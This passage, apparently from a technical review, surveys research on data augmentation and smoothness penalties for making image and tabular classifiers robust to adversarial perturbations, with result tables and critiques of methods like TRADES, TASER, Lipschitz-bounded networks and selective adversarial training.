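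All the networks for detecting malware were robust from the start, so the researchers excluded the malware dataset from the comparison of augmentations. The table shows the results for the other four datasets with ordinary training and no augmentation. Each range covers the five kinds of network.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting botnet traffic | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
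| Credit scoring | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Detecting phishing links | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Survival in intensive care | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |

Networks with almost the same accuracy on clean data can therefore differ enormously under attack, even before any augmentation.

Simonetto and colleagues then added synthetic rows from five kinds of generator, including CTGAN (a GAN for tables) and GOGGLE (which models how the features depend on each other). A sixth method adapts CutMix to tables by combining a random half of one row's features with the remaining features from another row. Half the rows in each training batch were real and half were synthetic.

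For botnet traffic and phishing links, some augmentations made ordinarily trained networks more robust and others made them less robust, although clean accuracy hardly changed. CTGAN gave the best clean accuracy on all the tasks. For phishing links, ordinary training with CTGAN or GOGGLE rows could produce more robust networks than adversarial training without augmentation. This benefit was much larger than any from augmentation on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, but it did not hold across tasks, and no augmentation was best everywhere.

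Adversarial training made the results more consistent. In 16 of the 20 combinations of task and network, adding at least one of the augmentations improved robustness further. CutMix was best in seven of the 20, more often than any of the generators.

This does not contradict the poor results for CutMix on images, because the tabular version only combines rows of the same class and leaves the label unchanged. Its success is consistent with the suspicion that mixing labels as well as inputs causes the harm, but images and tables differ in too many other ways to test this. The benchmark doesn't measure smoothness, so it is still unclear whether roughness would identify the vulnerable networks. A test of this would have to use only random points that respect the relationships between features. Simonetto and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore those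 relationships was unrelated to robustness to attacks that respect them.

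## Experiments with augmentation in robust training

Flips and crops still help in adversarial training, even though it already looks for the most damaging perturbation of every training image, because robustness around those images carries over poorly to new ones.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually holds steady when training continues long after the network fits its training images. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter showed that in adversarial training, by contrast, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. They called this pattern robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, under both L2 and L∞ attacks. Stopping training near the peak gave as much robustness as almost all the refinements of adversarial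 training that researchers had proposed by then.

More varied data is a standard remedy for overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried two ways of varying it, CutOut and MixUp, and neither improved much on early stopping when used alone. Their networks already trained with flips and crops, so this result applies only to adding further augmentation.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) reported a clear gain from combining augmentation with weight averaging. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which holds a running average of the parameters produced during training and makes the predictions. After each step, for example, each parameter in the copy might become 99.9 per cent of its old value plus 0.1 per cent of the current network's value. On CIFAR-10, the best network reached 60.07 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 without extra data, 2.93 percentage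 points above the previous best. For L2 attacks with a budget of about 0.5, the gain was 2.16 points.

Augmentation and averaging probably help only when used together. Without enough augmentation, robust accuracy starts to fall soon after its peak, and the average includes more and more overfitted parameters. Augmentation delays this fall, so the average can combine many versions of the network that are about equally robust but make different mistakes.

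Methods that combine parts of different images, such as CutMix, worked best in robust training. But in the 2024 experiments of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues, CutMix alone made ordinarily trained networks much easier to attack. One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary training teaches the network to give the right answer only for the pasted image, whereas adversarial training also teaches it to give the right answer for the nearby image it gets most wrong.

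### Flips and crops with TRADES

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without flips and crops. They used TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions at an image and at the worst nearby point. Without augmentation, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 22.0 per cent. Flips alone raised it to 28.7 per cent, and flips and crops together raised it to 34.4 per cent.

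Accuracy on clean images rose from 67.2 to 74.1 per cent, which accounts for 6.9 points of this 12.4-point gain. The other 5.5 points came from a fall in boundary error, the share of images that the network classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies when attacked. Flips alone lowered boundary error by only 1.6 points, and adding crops lowered it by another 3.9.

The same augmentation barely improves robustness without a robust objective. Kozyra and Reinert trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, without augmentation, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0 per cent. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used the same architecture with classical augmentation, and robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed below 1 per cent even under PGD. Augmentation therefore adds at most about 1 point in ordinary training, compared with 12 points with TRADES. The objective makes the network robust near its training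 images, and varied data helps that robustness extend to new ones.

The 12-point gain may overstate what augmentation adds to a well-tuned network. Even 34.4 per cent is low for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and these networks trained for 200 passes through the data, long enough for robust overfitting. Some of the gain could come from delaying that overfitting, which early stopping can also do. Stopping each network at its peak robust accuracy would separate this effect from any other benefit of augmentation.

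### When a smoothness penalty backfires

Kozyra and Reinert designed their experiment to test a smoothness penalty called TASER. It adds to the training loss a multiple of the average of

(∇²f + s·∇f)²,

after subtracting the mean of the bracketed quantity over each batch of images. Here f is approximately the best rival's score minus the correct class's score, and ∇f and ∇²f are its input gradient and Laplacian. The vector s is the direction in which an image most quickly becomes more typical of the training data. A pretrained image generator supplies an estimate of s.

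The first term depends on the function's curvature. The second depends on its slope, but only along s, which near a thin surface of natural images mostly points back towards the surface. The penalty therefore discourages steep changes in the direction that leads off the data. If the inputs followed a standard normal distribution, the average penalty would equal the average squared gradient plus the average sum of squared second derivatives. For real images, the weight on the gradient can be negative in some directions, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee a small slope.

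Without augmentation, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.6 to 9.9 points across five kinds of adversarial training, and changed clean accuracy by half a point on average. The gain with TRADES was 8.8 points, but it fell to 2.6 when the researchers also used adversarial weight perturbation, which computes the loss with slightly altered parameters to favour flat minima. Weight perturbation alone added 8.4 points, so the effects of the two methods seem to overlap.

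Kozyra and Reinert then repeated the TRADES runs with three levels of augmentation.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, TRADES | Clean accuracy with penalty | AutoAttack accuracy, TRADES | AutoAttack accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 65.9% | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| Flips | 72.3% | 65.4% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Flips and crops | 74.1% | 61.9% | 34.4% | 25.7% |

The penalty raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation and lowered it by 8.7 points with flips and crops. The 1.3-point gain with flips alone is too small to rely on, because two TRADES runs without augmentation or penalty differed by 3.1 points. But the loss with flips and crops is large. It also appeared under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, where robust accuracy fell from 49 to 38 per cent.

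The researchers suggest that the estimate of s is wrong for altered images, because they used the same image generator at every level of augmentation. This explanation fits crops, which shift the picture and pad the exposed edge, better than it fits flips. A mirrored photograph is about as typical as the original, yet with flips alone the drop in clean accuracy grew from 1.3 to 6.9 points. Another possibility is that a penalty of fixed strength becomes too restrictive when the network has more varied images to fit. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

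The conflict does not always arise. In a different experiment without adversarial training, Kozyra and Reinert trained a CIFAR-10 network on flipped and cropped images but calculated the penalty on the unaltered ones, using an image generator trained on flipped and cropped images. They also chose the penalty's strength using validation images. The penalty raised accuracy from 89.3 to 92.2 per cent on clean images and from 73.4 to 81.8 per cent on images with everyday corruptions. A plain gradient penalty, which treats all directions alike, did nearly as well on the corrupted images, at 81.4 per cent.

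Smoothness is therefore a poor goal in itself. A smoothness penalty can compensate for a lack of data but interfere with learning once augmentation adds variety. A developer who tuned the penalty on unaugmented images would have kept it and lost robustness after switching to the usual augmentation. Robust accuracy under the complete training recipe is a better measure of whether the penalty helps.

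### Generated images

Generated images extend the range of data much further than flips and crops. According to Brau and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by using 300 million different images from a diffusion model, or 6,000 for every real training image. The network reached about 74 per cent robust accuracy after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scored little more than a percentage point higher, at 75.28 per cent.

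The 2024 study also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts robust accuracy from training resources. It predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90 per cent, and that closing the remaining gap would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but the computation required would be infeasible even if the estimate were far too high.

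Some of the remaining failures may not be mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90 per cent, because some no longer match their original labels. An attack on a very robust network can therefore change an image's true class even with a perturbation of 8/255, contrary to the assumption that perturbations this small never do.

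Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that diffusion images barely changed robustness in ordinary training. Their experiment replaced real photographs with generated ones, so it didn't test the effect of a larger dataset. Still, with an ordinary loss, a generated image of a frog only trains the network to classify one more point as "frog". With adversarial training, it trains the network to classify a small region around that point as "frog", and fitting 300 million such regions leaves the network much less capacity to memorise particular images.

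### Networks with a fixed slope limit

In adversarial training, more data could increase robust accuracy by making the function less steep or by increasing the margins. Lipschitz-bounded networks let researchers separate these two effects because their design limits the slope before training begins.

The usual way to build a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is to prevent each layer from increasing the distance between any two inputs, since a chain of such layers can't increase it either. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, one can divide the weights by the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any input. Other methods calculate the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives permitted values, or move the weights only along the set of permitted values during training. A penalty on excessive stretching is simpler, but it may leave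 the layer slightly over the limit.

For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the guaranteed L2 distance is the margin divided by √2. Brau and colleagues compare a standard 56-layer network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on the same CIFAR-10 image. The standard network has a margin of 10.2, but this margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The bounded network has a guaranteed distance of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

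Training therefore has to favor large margins. One common loss subtracts √2 × ε, where ε is the target distance, from the correct class's score before comparing it with the others, so the correct class has to lead by at least that much. For a target distance of 0.5, the required lead is 0.71.

Certified accuracy is then the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a large enough margin. Brau and colleagues report that it rises steadily with the number of generated training images, by up to 8 percentage points. The slope limit in the certificate stays at 1, so the added data can improve proven robustness only through larger margins and more correct answers on test images.

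Prach and Lampert (2025), whose results Brau and colleagues summarise, found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the logarithm of the number of training images. Each doubling adds about 5 points, so a gain of 10 points takes about four times as much data and a gain of 20 points about sixteen times as much. This trend must eventually end, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

These percentages also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in a widely used certification program. One model received certificates for 98.42 per cent of MNIST test digits at a distance of 1.58, even though an attack could find adversarial examples within that distance. A common method of calculating a layer's largest stretch gives too low a value if stopped early, which makes the certified distance too large.

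### Choosing which images to attack

Augmentation can also measure sensitivity during training. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, use it to save computation by attacking only the images around which the network seems least stable. For an image x and an altered copy x̃, they calculate

‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖,

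where f gives the list of class scores. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The altered copies come from a mixture of flips, shifts, changes of shape and erased patches that Li and Spratling designed in 2023 to improve adversarial training. In each batch, the method runs PGD on the 20 or 30 per cent of images with the highest values and trains on the rest unchanged.

Like any slope measured between two inputs, this ratio is only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. A high value means that the function is steep somewhere between the image and its altered copy, but a low value is much weaker evidence that the function is smooth. This is because a flip or a shift moves the image much farther than an attacker is allowed to move it, and in a direction that the attacker wouldn't choose.

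The researchers justify their choice with a theorem that a network can have a large margin at an image and still be arbitrarily steep nearby. In the proof's example, the gap between two classes is A at the image and falls by n per unit of distance, where A and n can be chosen freely. But the boundary is at a distance of A/n, so ranking images by slope alone can put them in the wrong order, as it can with networks.

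The method nevertheless did well in the experiments. The table gives robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. The attacks during training used the same budgets but took 40 steps for MNIST and 10 for the others.

| Images attacked during training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.86% | 36.09% | 14.21% | 8.81% |
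| 20%, random | 91.82% | 31.95% | 10.22% | 8.79% |
| 20%, by margin | 91.60% | 31.92% | 12.83% | 5.85% |
| 20%, by change under augmentation | 93.52% | 38.49% | 18.27% | 12.90% |

The comparison with random selection is the most informative, because both methods attack the same number of images. Selecting images by sensitivity instead adds 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on CIFAR-100, so the measure seems to identify useful images to attack. Augmentation is used here only to choose the images, and the network doesn't train on the augmented copies.

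It is less certain that attacking a fifth of the training images works better than attacking all of them. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on attacked images reached just 36.09 per cent accuracy under attack, while Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8 per cent in 2017 with a different network and a 20-step attack. Even the network with ordinary training reached only 83.5 per cent on clean images, well below the 95 per cent that good training can achieve. The advantage of selective training may disappear against a better-trained baseline. The tests also used only one attack, PGD.

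Selective training cut training time by 14 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 18.7 minutes to 16.1, and by 56 per cent on CIFAR-100, from 36.6 minutes to 16.0. This difference is puzzling because the two datasets have the same number of images of the same size, and Asante and colleagues used the same architecture for both, so the amount of computation should be almost identical. Full adversarial training probably ran under different conditions on the two datasets, so the smaller saving is the safer estimate.

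### Penalising the response to noise

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, avoid attacks during training altogether. For each training image x, their method draws one noisy copy y and adds the penalty

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²),

where φ is the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The penalty is zero if the embedding changes by no more than L times as much as the image. It resembles the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues, but measures the slope between two points and tolerates slopes below L. Each noisy copy needs only one extra pass through the network, whereas PGD needs several passes forwards and backwards.

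After training, the researchers fixed the embedding and tried three classifiers on it. Two were linear, and the third learned one typical image per class, called a prototype, and assigned each input to the class whose prototype was nearest in the embedding. If the embedding satisfies the limit L and the classifier tolerates changes of up to r in the embedding, the complete network tolerates changes of up to r/L in the image.

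The results were best on MNIST. With prototypes and the penalty, the network kept about 53 per cent accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.2, while every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The average L2 change needed for the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 1.57 to 2.93, and clean accuracy didn't fall.

On colour photographs, the benefit was small or absent. With a prototype classifier, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.194 on CIFAR-10 with or without the penalty. On ImageNette, the penalty raised the average from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs. With a linear classifier, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on ImageNette. Khan and colleagues report in one passage that the penalty clearly helped the linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 at small budgets, and in another that it didn't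 help them.

The results were weak partly because training didn't enforce the limit. With L set to 0.032, the embedding exceeded it for 25 per cent of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. Its average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, two and a half times the target. A penalty ten times as strong reduced violations to 40 per cent but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5 to 67.0 per cent. The guarantee of r/L therefore doesn't apply, and the researchers present their robustness results as empirical.

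Random noise is also a poor way to find the steepest direction. If the embedding is nearly linear over these distances, the steepest direction in 3,072 dimensions can be up to 55 times as steep as a typical one, so an average stretch of 0.081 is compatible with a stretch of about 4.5 in that direction. The penalty limits an attacker more on MNIST, where the factor is at most 28 because there are only 784 dimensions, and the average stretch had fallen to 0.028.

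As with the Jacobian penalty, the network can also reduce this penalty by shrinking its output, which here brings the prototypes closer together and lowers r. The researchers acknowledge this, and found that setting L to zero, which penalises any response to noise, gave almost the same training curves as setting it to 0.032.

The attacks were moderately strong. PGD used a single random start, with 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets. Khan and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack. They also warn of an error in their early experiments, where they included the smoothness penalty in the loss that the attack maximized. This diverted the attack from changing the label and made the networks look much more robust than they were.
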